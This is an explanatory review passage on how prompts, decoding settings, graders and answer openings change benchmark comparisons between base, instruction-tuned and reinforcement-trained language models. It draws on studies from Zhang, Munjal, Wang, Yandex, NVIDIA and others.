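Zhang and colleagues looked for the places in an output where training makes the difference. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested the base and trained models on 120 AIME problems, with 16 samples per problem. Every model received the same chat prompt, which asked for a boxed answer. Training had used a different prompt, with the answer on a line beginning "Answer:", so the test did not favor the trained model by repeating its training format.

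In the main experiment, both models received the same unfinished text at each step. The program sampled from the base model when both models had the same most probable next token, and otherwise used the trained model's choice. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 in an average output of 6,217.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
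| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright, I" | 11.6 | 35.0 |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token at each disagreement | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

The replacements recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, they recovered at least 86% for each of three model pairs, including one based on Llama-3.2-3B. However, the share of tokens replaced, 4%, does not measure how much of the skill came from the trained model. The trained model had to process the whole text to make each choice, and each replacement affected everything the base model generated next. With the replacements, the outputs were almost twice as long as the base model's own.

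Every output with replacements began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Forcing only this first word on the base model recovered 35% of the gain. Part of this recovery may come from formatting, since the base model sometimes began by continuing the chat template instead of solving the problem. The 35% is also rough, because forcing "Alright, I" instead recovered only 17%, and the base model's score varied by about 2 points between runs.

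Later replacements added another 5.2 points (95% interval, 3.1 to 7.6), or 56% of the gain. Most of these replacements changed ordinary wording, and only 2.6% involved opening or pause words such as "Wait" or the prefix "Re". A fixed rule that inserted "Wait" after certain formulas lowered the base model's score to 4.5%, so imitating the trained model's style was not enough to produce the gain.

Missing answers explain little of the gain from training in this experiment. About 12% of the base model's AIME outputs had no final answer. If those outputs had contained answers as accurate as the rest, the model's score would have risen from 10.0% to 11.4%, an increase equal to 15% of the gain from training.

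## Base and instruction-tuned models on the same problems

Most of the unfair comparisons described so far put the base model at a disadvantage. But in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) report that some base models scored more than 30 points higher than their own instruction-tuned versions. They tested eight pairs of models, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, and measured pass@20 on four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, Math-Perturb Hard (altered MATH problems) and MedCalc (clinical calculations).

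### The zero-shot lead on GSM8K

The table gives their GSM8K scores in per cent.

| Model | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, eight-shot | Tuned, eight-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
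| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

In the zero-shot setting, seven of the eight base models outscored their instruction-tuned versions, and Llama3-70B had the largest lead, 32.7 points. With eight demonstrations in the prompt, its lead shrank to 3.9 points, and the tuned model was ahead in four of the eight pairs. Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuned models rely more on particular prompting patterns than on their own reasoning.

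The tuned models' zero-shot scores are hard to accept as measures of arithmetic ability, though. The smallest tuned model scored 84.8%, far above the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 at 67.6%. Kimi-K2 also solved 94.2% of MATH-500, which is much harder, so a lack of reasoning ability does not explain why it failed about a third of the grade-school word problems.

The appendix on implementation suggests a simpler cause. The tuned models had to return JSON, a structured text format, with one field for the reasoning and another for a short answer. The base models did not have to, because a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, extracted the first final answer from their outputs. If a tuned model wrote "18 dollars" in its answer field, a strict comparison with the key could mark it wrong, and demonstrations would help by showing the expected form. Munjal and colleagues repaired malformed JSON automatically,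 but they report no extraction rates, so readers cannot tell how many correct solutions the scoring missed. They also do not print the base models' prompt or say whether they used chat templates.

### How chain-of-thought decoding works

The two groups differed in decoding as well. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues used chain-of-thought (CoT) decoding, a method that Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, proposed for getting a base model to reason without being asked to. It has four steps:

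1. Give the model the question in a plain format, "Q:" followed by the question and "A:".
2. Find the k most probable first tokens of the answer, usually with k = 10.
3. Start one output from each of these tokens and continue it with greedy decoding.
4. Keep the output in which the model is most confident of its final answer.

Confidence here means the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens, averaged over the tokens of the final answer:

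confidence = (1/n) × Σ [p(likeliest token) − p(second-likeliest token)]

where n is the number of tokens in the answer.

In one of their examples, the problem is to find the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that, and the correct answer is $64. With greedy decoding, the base model PaLM-2 Large immediately answered "$60.00", with a confidence of 0.029. When decoding started from the tenth most likely first token instead, the output began "We can calculate", worked through the steps and reached $64, with a confidence of 0.994.

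Ordinary sampling helps much less than CoT decoding with this prompt, because a base model strongly tends to answer directly, so most samples start in similar ways. On GSM8K, the base model Mistral-7B scored 9.9% with greedy decoding, 12.9% with a majority vote over ten samples and 25.1% with CoT decoding. When Wang and Zhou added a step-by-step cue to the prompt, the difference nearly disappeared, with the vote scoring 39.4% and CoT decoding 40.2%.

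Munjal and colleagues generated 20 outputs in this way for each question. They measured pass@20, so they did not need the confidence step. They counted a base model's answer to a question as correct if any of its 20 outputs contained the right answer.

### Twenty branches against twenty near-copies

The tuned models also produced 20 outputs per question, by repeated sampling at a temperature of 0.05. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1:

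p′(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

A temperature of 0.05 raises each token's relative probability to the 20th power. A token half as probable as the most likely one is then about a millionth as likely to be picked, and even a token 90% as probable is only 12% as likely. The 20 outputs will therefore mostly repeat the greedy one, differing only where two tokens are nearly tied.

The tuned models' pass@20 is therefore probably close to their pass@1, while the base models got 20 attempts, each starting with a different first token. By the earlier formula for pass@k, that can be a very large advantage. The base models' attempts are not independent draws, but they vary far more than samples at temperature 0.05.

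Wang and Zhou's results show that such a mismatch can reverse a ranking. They applied CoT decoding to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, prompting the tuned version in its own instruction format. Year parity is a set of 100 questions about whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Base, greedy | Base, CoT decoding | Tuned, greedy | Tuned, CoT decoding |
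|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9 | 25.1 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| MultiArith | 14.3 | 45.7 | 37.8 | 66.5 |
| Year parity | 35.0 | 66.0 | 62.2 | 73.5 |

The tuned model leads on all three benchmarks when both models use the same decoding. When only the base model uses CoT decoding, the base model leads by 8 points on MultiArith and by 4 on year parity. The tuned model also gained from CoT decoding, because it still sometimes answered before reasoning. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), which extends the method to questions without a fixed answer format, also reports gains for models trained to reason.

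In their limitations section, Munjal and colleagues leave sampling the tuned models in the same way as the base models to future work. They say they wanted to see whether tuned models still do better when base models get a stronger sampling strategy. They answered that narrower question, at least for the prompts they used. Their results do not show that instruction tuning made the models worse at reasoning, because the prompt, the decoding and the method of extracting answers all changed along with the model. Sampling the tuned models at an ordinary temperature would have removed much of this problem with little extra work.

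### Guesses and repeated rows on MedCalc

On MedCalc, six of the eight base models beat their tuned versions zero-shot. Munjal and colleagues think this suggests that the gains from instruction tuning do not carry over to an unfamiliar domain. The scores by category suggest another explanation. The table compares the percentage scores of the smallest base model and the largest tuned one.

| Model | Diagnosis | Risk | Severity | Physical | Lab | Dosage | Date |
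|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 93.3 | 65.8 | 48.8 | 36.7 | 30.3 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi-K2, tuned | 68.3 | 64.6 | 48.8 | 88.8 | 72.2 | 55.0 | 46.7 |

The small base model matches or beats a tuned model more than a thousand times its size in three categories and loses badly in the other four. Those three consist mostly of clinical scores, whose values are small whole numbers. Branching on the 20 most likely first tokens can produce an output for nearly every digit, and pass@20 counts a problem as correct if any of the outputs is right. Guessing is far less likely to produce the correct date, dose or laboratory value. The base model leads in diagnosis and risk in all eight pairs, but in lab and date questions in only five. Checking the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers, as described earlier for GSM8K, would show how much of the lead comes from guessing.

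Some of the MedCalc figures may also be wrong. The zero-shot rows for the SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B base models are identical in six of the seven categories and differ by less than a point in the seventh. Their overall scores, 61.89% and 62.08%, differ by two questions out of more than a thousand. Two models from different developers are unlikely to agree this closely by chance, especially since SmolLM-3B scored 30 points higher on GSM8K and 43 points higher on MATH-500. Both models' scores also fell by 16 to 17 points when the prompt included a demonstration, while those of the other six base models rose by 9 to 20. Munjal and colleagues do not explain the match. If one row is a copy of the other, at least one of the two largest gaps on MedCalc has no support.

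The row for the Qwen3-0.6B base model with one demonstration is also identical, in all seven categories, to the zero-shot row for the Qwen3-8B base model. Every base model has the same scores in the zero-shot test as in a test without the step-by-step cue. That last repeat may be harmless, since Munjal and colleagues mention reusing stored outputs where they could, but because of it their comparison of the two prompts can't show whether the cue helps base models.

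### Two graders on MATH-500

The choice of grader affects the comparison on MATH-500, as the choice of extractor did for reinforcement-trained models. Munjal and colleagues used two rule-based graders, a standard one and Math-Verify. With the standard grader, the Qwen3-14B base model leads its tuned version by 10.8 points, 88.8% to 78.0%. With Math-Verify, it leads by 0.8 points, 85.2% to 84.4%, a difference of four problems. For Qwen3-8B, a 12.4-point lead with the standard grader becomes an exact tie with Math-Verify, and for Kimi-K2, which model is ahead depends on the grader.

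Neither grader is clearly better. In the examples that Munjal and colleagues checked by hand, Math-Verify failed to recognize 1/4 when it was written with the LaTeX command \dfrac instead of \frac, and both graders rejected "C" when the answer key had "(C)". The JSON requirement can also damage correct fractions from the tuned models, because a JSON parser reads the \f in \frac as a page break unless the model doubles the backslash.

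The tuned Llama3-3B scores well above its base model with both graders, by 38.2 points with the standard grader and 30.6 with Math-Verify, even though the base model had the more generous decoding. Tuning evidently helped this small model produce answers that the graders accept, but it is unclear from the scores how much of the gain came from better mathematics.

The results on Math-Perturb Hard add little to the comparison because the published table contains only tuned models. These models scored much lower there than on MATH-500. Llama3-70B, for example, fell from 59.8% to 22.2% with the standard grader. Without the base models' scores, it is unclear whether the drop reflects harder problems or a weakness that came from tuning. The size of the drop also depends on the grader, as Qwen3-14B fell by 38 points with one and by 16 with the other.

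### Three designs for a fair comparison

Even with the same decoding and grader for both models, an evaluator still has to choose the prompts. The evaluator can give both models the same prompt, give each the kind of prompt it was trained for (its native prompt), or try several prompts on each model and keep the best.

| Design | Question it answers | Whom it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | How did tuning change the response to this particular text? | The model whose training text looks more like the prompt |
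| Native prompts | How well does each model do when used as intended? | The tuned model, because its developer supplies a format and trains the model on it |
| Best of several | How well can each model do with a prompt chosen for it? | The model whose scores vary more between prompts |

None of these designs is neutral. A shared prompt has to be either text to complete, which suits the base model, or a request to carry out, which suits the tuned one. Native prompts match practical use, but a base model has no official prompt, so its score depends on how well the evaluator guesses what will work. The comparison by Munjal and colleagues doesn't fit any of the designs exactly, because the JSON request given to the tuned models was not a format their developers had recommended.

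### False beliefs, with one prompt and then another

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) first gave every model the same prompt. They tested 41 open models on 192 short passages in which one character moves an object, with or without another character's knowledge. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to "garage" and "fridge".

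The models averaged 56.4%, and the best reached 74.5%, compared with about 83% for people. The 21 tuned models averaged 59.4%, which implies about 53% for the 20 base models. The base group included all the older Pythia models, which have no tuned versions, so that gap does not measure the effect of tuning. In a regression that also included model size and the amount of training text, instruction tuning had no significant effect.

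Trott and colleagues recognized that giving models a text to complete might put the tuned models at a disadvantage. As a check, they put each passage in the model's own chat template, asked "Where does David think the wine is?" and began the assistant's reply with "David thinks the wine is in the". The tuned models' average rose 2.6 points to 62%, but the best score did not improve, so the original prompt had not hidden human-level performance, which was the researchers' main concern. The prompt matters more for comparing base and tuned models, because the rise is over 40% of the original 6-point gap between the group averages, and the base models did not get a question version of their own.

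### The same direction with different gaps

Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, ran both the base and instruction-tuned models with both kinds of prompt, which makes the effect of the prompt easier to isolate. The test used 5,120 pairs of responses from RewardBench, each with one response marked as preferred. A model agrees with the benchmark on a pair if it gives the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token. The table shows agreement in per cent for four sizes of Qwen2.5, with gaps in percentage points.

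| Size | Plain: base | Plain: tuned | Gap | Chat template: base | Chat template: tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 61.5 | 62.5 | 1.0 | 61.5 | 63.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.5B | 66.5 | 67.2 | 0.6 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 1.5 |
| 3B | 69.3 | 72.3 | 3.0 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 8.3 |
| 7B | 72.6 | 77.1 | 4.4 | 73.2 | 77.8 | 4.6 |

The tuned model leads in all eight comparisons, but the size of its lead depends on the prompt. At 3 billion parameters, the lead is 3.0 points with the plain prompt and 8.3 with the chat template, almost entirely because the template raises the tuned model's score. The lead at 3B is smaller than at 7B with the plain prompt but larger with the template, so the two prompts could lead to opposite conclusions about how the benefit of tuning changes with model size. For the two smallest sizes, the plain-prompt leads are within the margin of error.

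The template changed the base models' scores by at most 0.6 points, whereas Wu and colleagues found large drops when Qwen2.5 base models had to write solutions inside a chat template. In Li's test, the models only assigned probabilities to finished responses, so a template could not make them stop early, drift into other text or misplace an answer.

The average difference between the two log-probabilities was more sensitive to the prompt format than the share of agreements was. For the 7B pair, tuning raised the average difference by 0.15 with the plain prompt and by 0.47 with the template. A researcher who reported only this measure could make the effect of tuning look about three times as large by switching from the plain prompt to the template.

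### Questions for tuned models, statements for base models

In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 45 base and 50 tuned models on nearly 89,000 multiple-choice questions. Both types received the same instructions and options, but the prompts for tuned models ended with the question "Which is the correct answer?", and those for base models ended with an unfinished statement about the letter of the correct answer. When a space followed the final colon, several base models often ended their output immediately, but the tuned models did not have this problem.

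Bondielli and colleagues also turned every option into a full statement and checked whether the model assigned the highest probability to the true one. This test used no instructions, so base and tuned models received the same text. Accuracy on the statements rose slowly with model size and instruction tuning made little difference to it, while accuracy on the prompted questions rose steeply. The tuned models began to score higher on the questions than on the statements at much smaller sizes than the base models did. The researchers conclude that tuning mainly improves how a model turns its probability rankings into an answer, and does not greatly change the rankings themselves.

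That conclusion agrees with much of the evidence on reinforcement learning, but the native prompts weaken it. The tuned models' advantage appears when the two types had different prompts and shrinks when they had the same text, so some of it may come from the wording. An earlier experiment used the base-style prompt for all 51 of the models it tested, but it was meant to compare written letters with option probabilities. Accuracy rose with size at similar rates for both measures. Bondielli and colleagues don't report how far the tuned models led with the shared prompt, and readers would need those figures to separate the effect of wording from that of tuning.

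It is also unclear which format some base models received. The researchers' rule was to use a model's chat template if it had one, and they describe base models as having none. But Qwen2.5's base models come with a template, which Li used when running them. If the researchers applied their rule automatically, some base models had to complete a statement inside a chat template.

### When the native format hurts a tuned model

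An instruction-tuned model does not always do best with its own chat template. In the September 2026 test in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, chat templates lowered accuracy, and all six models were instruction-tuned. The label "BASE" in the paper's tables means that a model's layers run in their normal order, not that it is a base model. Since these models had been trained on chat markers, the result cannot support the idea that templates hurt base models because the markers are unfamiliar.

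The limit of 50 output tokens probably contributed to the loss. A tuned model in a chat tends to explain its work first, and 50 tokens leave little room for an answer after the explanation. An evaluator who allows thousands of tokens should not expect the same loss.

The same researchers compared six complete prompts on 10,000 mathematics questions. Their starting prompt asked for an answer "formatted strictly as \boxed{ANSWER}". Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder word into the box in 44% of its outputs. Qwen3-32B wrote no box in 98% of its outputs and scored 0.5%, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 19.4%. With a worked example inside a chat template, Qwen3-32B reached 51.4%, but no other prompt raised Llama's score above 19.4%. Using each model's best prompt therefore turns a 19-point lead for Llama into a 32-point lead for Qwen3-32B.

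With so many questions, picking the highest of several noisy scores adds very little to either figure, unlike on the small benchmarks discussed with OLMES. However, the chat prompts used a different answer extractor from the starting prompt, so the 51-point rise for Qwen is not purely an effect of the prompt. No single prompt was best for all six models. A prompt with one worked example and no chat template scored highest for four of them, but using it for all six would have put Qwen3-32B at 34.8%, nearly 17 points below its best.

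## Choosing prompts for the base models of 2026

The developer of a new base model has to compare it with rivals that have no official prompt. Yandex, the Russian search company, explained its approach in a November 2026 technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*. The model it describes has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Yandex tests base models with demonstrations on standard benchmarks and without them on hard problems.

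### When demonstrations help and when they get in the way

On most standard tests, Yandex uses five demonstrations and greedy decoding. On reasoning tests, the demonstrations include written-out reasoning, and their quality and length affected scores. On MATH-500, longer reasoning in the demonstrations generally raised scores, though not equally for every model, so Yandex chose demonstrations that worked well for several models. A language model judges the MATH-500 answers, so fewer correct answers should be marked wrong because of their format. For public benchmarks, Yandex first tries to reproduce published scores and investigates differences in either direction.

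A demonstration can also change which question the model answers. When asked how old the poet Lermontov was, a model in one Yandex experiment gave his age at death, 26. After a demonstration that gave Pushkin's year of birth, it answered "1814", Lermontov's year of birth, though it still gave ages for living people. Its training data included many answers that listed an age together with dates. After Yandex retrained the model with more varied versions of those answers, the effect disappeared in the examples Yandex tested.

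For hard problems, Yandex leaves out demonstrations because it worries that they can limit how long a model reasons. It reports pass@k with 8 or 32 attempts because base models often make formatting errors and their outputs vary a lot. This resembles the earlier comparisons of base and reinforcement-trained models at large k. Yandex does not give the wording of its zero-shot prompts, which makes these scores harder to reproduce.

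### Three tied models that separate without a demonstration

LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems that require finding an algorithm and writing it as code. Yandex ran versions 5 and 6 both ways. The scores are percentages.

| Base model | One demonstration, pass@1 | Zero-shot, pass@1 | Zero-shot, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5 | 60.4 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4 | 51.9 | 82.1 |
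| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4 | 34.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.1 | Not listed | Not listed |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6 | Not listed | Not listed |

The first three models are tied with one demonstration, but without it Yandex's model leads Nemotron by almost 26 points. Yandex left DeepSeek out of the zero-shot table because it scored close to zero in every setting tried. A lack of ability can hardly explain those scores, since DeepSeek solved 38.1% of these problems with one demonstration and 80.7% of MATH-500 with several.

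The two tests also differ in decoding. The one-demonstration scores come from greedy decoding, and the zero-shot scores from sampling at temperature 1.0 with a presence penalty of 1.5. This penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared in the output. At temperature 1.0, it divides the token's probability relative to a new token's by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The penalty can stop a model from repeating itself endlessly, but it may also hurt generated code, because a program has to reuse its variable names. Nemotron's 16-point fall could come from the missing demonstration, the sampling, the penalty or a combination of these.

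Yandex was also comparing its own model with competitors, and only the zero-shot test favors its model. Even on that test, the model's lead over Qwen shrinks from 8.5 points with one attempt to 0.8 with eight, and Qwen leads by 73.7% to 68.9% on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The protocol also does not seem to have put Nemotron at a disadvantage on every benchmark. Yandex measured a zero-shot pass@32 of 90.0% for Nemotron on AIME 2026, while its developer, NVIDIA, had reported 53.3% on AIME 2024 with the same number of attempts. The two exams may differ in difficulty, but 27 problems solved instead of 16 suggests that Yandex's settings suited the model at least as well as NVIDIA's did.

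### What a late reasoning stage adds

Yandex ended pretraining with a separate stage of 280 billion tokens, which included long solutions to hard problems and records of models using tools. Its tests before and after this stage help explain what a zero-shot score measures. Scores are percentages, and gains are in percentage points.

| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026, zero-shot pass@32 | 24.3 | 96.9 | 72.6 |
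| AIME 2026, zero-shot pass@32 | 33.3 | 96.7 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces, zero-shot pass@8 | 23.3 | 68.9 | 45.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, zero-shot pass@5 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 43.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, one demonstration, pass@5 | 63.1 | 69.0 | 5.9 |
| MATH-500, with demonstrations | 86.6 | 91.1 | 4.5 |

The two LiveCodeBench rows show very different gains from the same training. Before the reasoning stage, a single demonstration raised the score by 26 points. Afterward, the model scored 12 points higher without the demonstration. A large part of the zero-shot gain must therefore come from the model starting to reason at length without being shown how. If each checkpoint is scored with whichever prompt works better for it, the score rises from 63.1% to 80.9%. This gain of about 18 points is well below the 44 points in the zero-shot row but three times the gain with a demonstration.

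Yandex argues that the stage taught more than a response format. After both checkpoints received the same supervised fine-tuning, the one with the reasoning stage still scored 3.8 points higher on HMMT and 6.6 points higher on Codeforces, measured by pass@1. These gaps are small compared with the gains in the table, although those use pass@k. Yandex's HMMT scores are consistent with a set of only 33 problems, so 3.8 points is little more than one problem. The gaps may understate what the stage taught, because fine-tuning could have given the other checkpoint some of the same skills. The evidence is stronger for tasks that involve tools. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix faults in real software, the fine-tuned checkpoint scored 31.0% without the reasoning stage and 54.2% with it.

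A zero-shot score on a hard problem thus combines the ability to solve it with a tendency to begin a long solution unprompted. Someone choosing a model for reinforcement learning may want to measure both, since a model that already writes complete solutions will earn rewards from the start. But the same score can mislead someone comparing what models learned in pretraining. The Qwen2.5 models' success on bare questions raised a similar problem in early 2025, but researchers had to guess what was in the training data, whereas Yandex describes its late training data openly. Its base model has a chat template, which Yandex used to format the tool-use records during pretraining and recommends for further training.

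Reasoning data in pretraining does not guarantee a high zero-shot score. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA also included fine-tuning-style reasoning examples, yet its model scored much lower than Yandex's on zero-shot LiveCodeBench. The amount, timing and format of the examples may all matter. Yandex found that concentrating them in a final stage worked substantially better than mixing them into general pretraining.

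### NVIDIA's mostly few-shot tests

NVIDIA relies more on demonstrations. It tested the Nemotron 3 Super base model and two competing models with eight demonstrations on GSM8K and four on MATH, using greedy decoding. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses the same numbers for a larger model and four competing models. By October 2026, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA had kept the four demonstrations for MATH-500 but averaged the score over 32 sampled outputs, which makes it less dependent on a single run.

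The same demonstrations may not suit every model equally well. NVIDIA measured 84.8% on MATH for Nemotron 3 Super and 50.4% for GLM-4.5-Air. Yandex, which used longer reasoning in its demonstrations and a language model as judge, measured 84.8% and 60.2% on MATH-500. Nemotron's lead was 34 points in its developer's test and 25 in a competitor's. The use of MATH-500 instead of MATH is unlikely to explain why GLM-4.5-Air scored 10 points higher in Yandex's test while Nemotron scored the same.

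NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3 Super on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, without demonstrations. Its pretraining data included about 15 million synthetic exercises built from programming concepts that NVIDIA had extracted from HumanEval. Like HumanEval's problems, these exercises give a function name and a written description of what the function should do. Nemotron leads the rival Ling-flash by 9 points on HumanEval but by only 1 point on MBPP, another set of Python exercises, which NVIDIA tested with three demonstrations. Familiarity with the zero-shot format could explain part of the larger lead, though the two benchmarks also contain different problems.

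The form of multiple-choice questions matters here too. NVIDIA changed ARC-Challenge so that the model sees all the options together, but left OpenBookQA in what appears to be the cloze form. Nemotron 3 Super scored 96.1% on ARC-Challenge and 50.2% on OpenBookQA, and the gap is probably due more to the difference in form than to the model's knowledge of science.

For tasks that require many steps with tools, NVIDIA and Yandex each stopped trying to find a fair prompt for the base model and instead gave the checkpoints being compared the same fine-tuning before testing them. This removes most of the prompt problem, but the scores then measure how well a model responds to that particular training.

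### Two tokens worth 35 points

Even a fixed zero-shot prompt leaves the start of the answer to chance. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, supplied the first one or two tokens of the answer and let the model continue. With their main prompt, which asks the model to solve a problem step by step and put the answer after "Answer:", the base model Olmo-3-7B scored 41.5% on MATH-500. It scored 76.9% when its answer began with a period, a blank line and "Okay". Ten openings made with random tokens gave between 27% and 47%, so the gain depends on which opening is supplied.

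The prompt's last sentence has no final period, and most of the model's outputs begin with one. A breakdown of 2,000 outputs without a supplied opening shows that the text after the period makes a large difference.

| How the output begins | Share of outputs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Period and blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| Period and single line break | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

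Multiplying each share by its accuracy and adding the results gives the overall score of 41.5%. After a blank line, the model nearly always continued with "Okay" and reasoned at length. After a single line break, it often wrote "Answer" and stopped after a few words, or restated the problem under a heading. The blank line alone, without "Okay", raised the score to 76.6%.

Wang and colleagues find a good opening without an answer key, in four steps:

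1. Find the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model is most likely to produce, averaged over 100 problems from the MATH training set.
2. Sample 16 outputs from each opening on each of 30 training problems.
3. Discard any opening that leaves answers missing much more often than the ordinary prompt does.
4. Keep the opening whose final answers agree most.

They measure agreement by entropy, where p(a) is the share of a problem's outputs that give answer a:

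H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

If all 16 outputs give the answer 37, H is 0. If half give 37 and half give 96, H is 1 bit, and if all 16 differ, it is 4 bits. The ordinary prompt averaged 1.46 bits on Olmo-3-7B, and the chosen opening averaged 0.44. A model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer, but in a test of 500 openings on MATH-500, the chosen one scored within 1.1 points of the best.

The opening mainly affects how often the model succeeds, and has much less effect on which problems it can solve. In a larger run with 32 samples per problem, the opening raised pass@1 from 42.2% to 77.9% but pass@16 only from 94.0% to 95.4%. This supports Yandex's use of pass@k for zero-shot tests, at least for a model that sometimes starts well on its own. If a model almost never starts well, as may be the case for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, even 32 attempts could underestimate what it can do.

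Longer outputs do not fully explain the gain. The chosen opening increased the average length from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings led to outputs twice that long and scored below the ordinary prompt. When the researchers cut all outputs to the same length, the chosen opening was ahead from 1,000 tokens onward.

### How training data gives an opening its effect

A possible explanation is that "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo-3-7B's released mid-training data, a smaller and more selective set used after general pretraining. To test whether this association matters, Wang and colleagues repeated part of mid-training on edited text. In one version, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In another, they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a set of short question-and-answer documents. The table gives MATH-500 scores in per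 cent for three openings.

| Opening | Original data | "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Question:" also replaced by "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Blank line and "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| Blank line and "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |

"Chicken" led the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets when trained on the original data, but to solve the given problem when trained on the edited data. "Okay" kept its effect after the first edit, probably because the model had already learned the association in general pretraining. After the second edit, "Okay" made the model write a new question. The scores are low because these runs used only 10 billion tokens. With the full 100 billion, replacing the word raised the score with "Chicken" from 18.2% to 76.9%.

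Instructions in a prompt can work in a similar way. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text, the model scored 17% with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" and 15% with "Think step by step". So Kojima and colleagues' cue may work because its words often came before worked solutions in a base model's training text, rather than because the model understands it as a request.

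### Other models and other prompts

The next table gives MATH-500 scores in per cent for five base models. The Qwen3 models received a zero-shot prompt with a request for a boxed answer, and the others received the "Answer:" prompt. The openings vary by model and sometimes by prompt.

| Base model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with opening | Four demonstrations | Four demonstrations with opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
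| Olmo-3-7B | 42.2 | 77.9 | 38.8 | 67.5 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 69.8 | 85.2 | 44.4 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9 | 71.5 | 47.3 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2 | 86.6 | 52.3 | 83.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 19.3 | 50.6 | 38.0 | 38.2 |

Four of the five models scored lower with demonstrations than with the ordinary zero-shot prompt. The worked solutions, taken from a widely used set, were short, which fits Yandex's observation about reasoning length. When an opening followed the same demonstrations, all four scored higher than with the ordinary zero-shot prompt, so the short examples had not removed their ability to solve these problems. Few-shot scores on MATH, including those that developers publish for rival models, may therefore be well below what recent base models can do.

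The method failed on Llama-3.1-8B. With the "Answer:" prompt, 94% of its outputs had no readable answer, and no opening raised its score above 2%. Four demonstrations raised the score to 18.7%, and adding an opening then lowered it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already wrote solutions without help, gained only 2 to 3 points. On programming tasks, the openings chosen for mathematics lowered both Qwen3 models' scores by about 4 points when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

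The size of these effects also bears on what reinforcement learning adds. Ai2, Olmo's developer, released a version of Olmo-3-7B trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. It scored 75.0% on MATH-500, slightly below the base model with its opening. The base model scored 77.7% when it continued from the first tokens of a reinforcement-trained model's answers, while the trained model scored only 43.7% when it continued from the base model's first tokens. This effect is stronger than the one Zhang and colleagues found for Qwen3-4B, where the first word "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain. On harder problems, however, Ai2's trained model clearly outscored the base model with its opening, 35.2% to 23.3% on AIME 2024 and 30.0% to 22.7% on AIME 2025.

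An evaluator could run the same search on every base model in a comparison. It takes about 10,000 outputs per model and prompt, fewer than the 16,000 needed to test MATH-500 with 32 samples per problem. Because it uses separate training problems, it also avoids the upward bias of keeping the best of several test scores. However, it would not have helped Llama-3.1-8B, and it covers only openings that a model is fairly likely to write. For SmolLM3 on HumanEval, the search selected "The", which scored 21.8%, and left out "Okay", which scored 45.8%.
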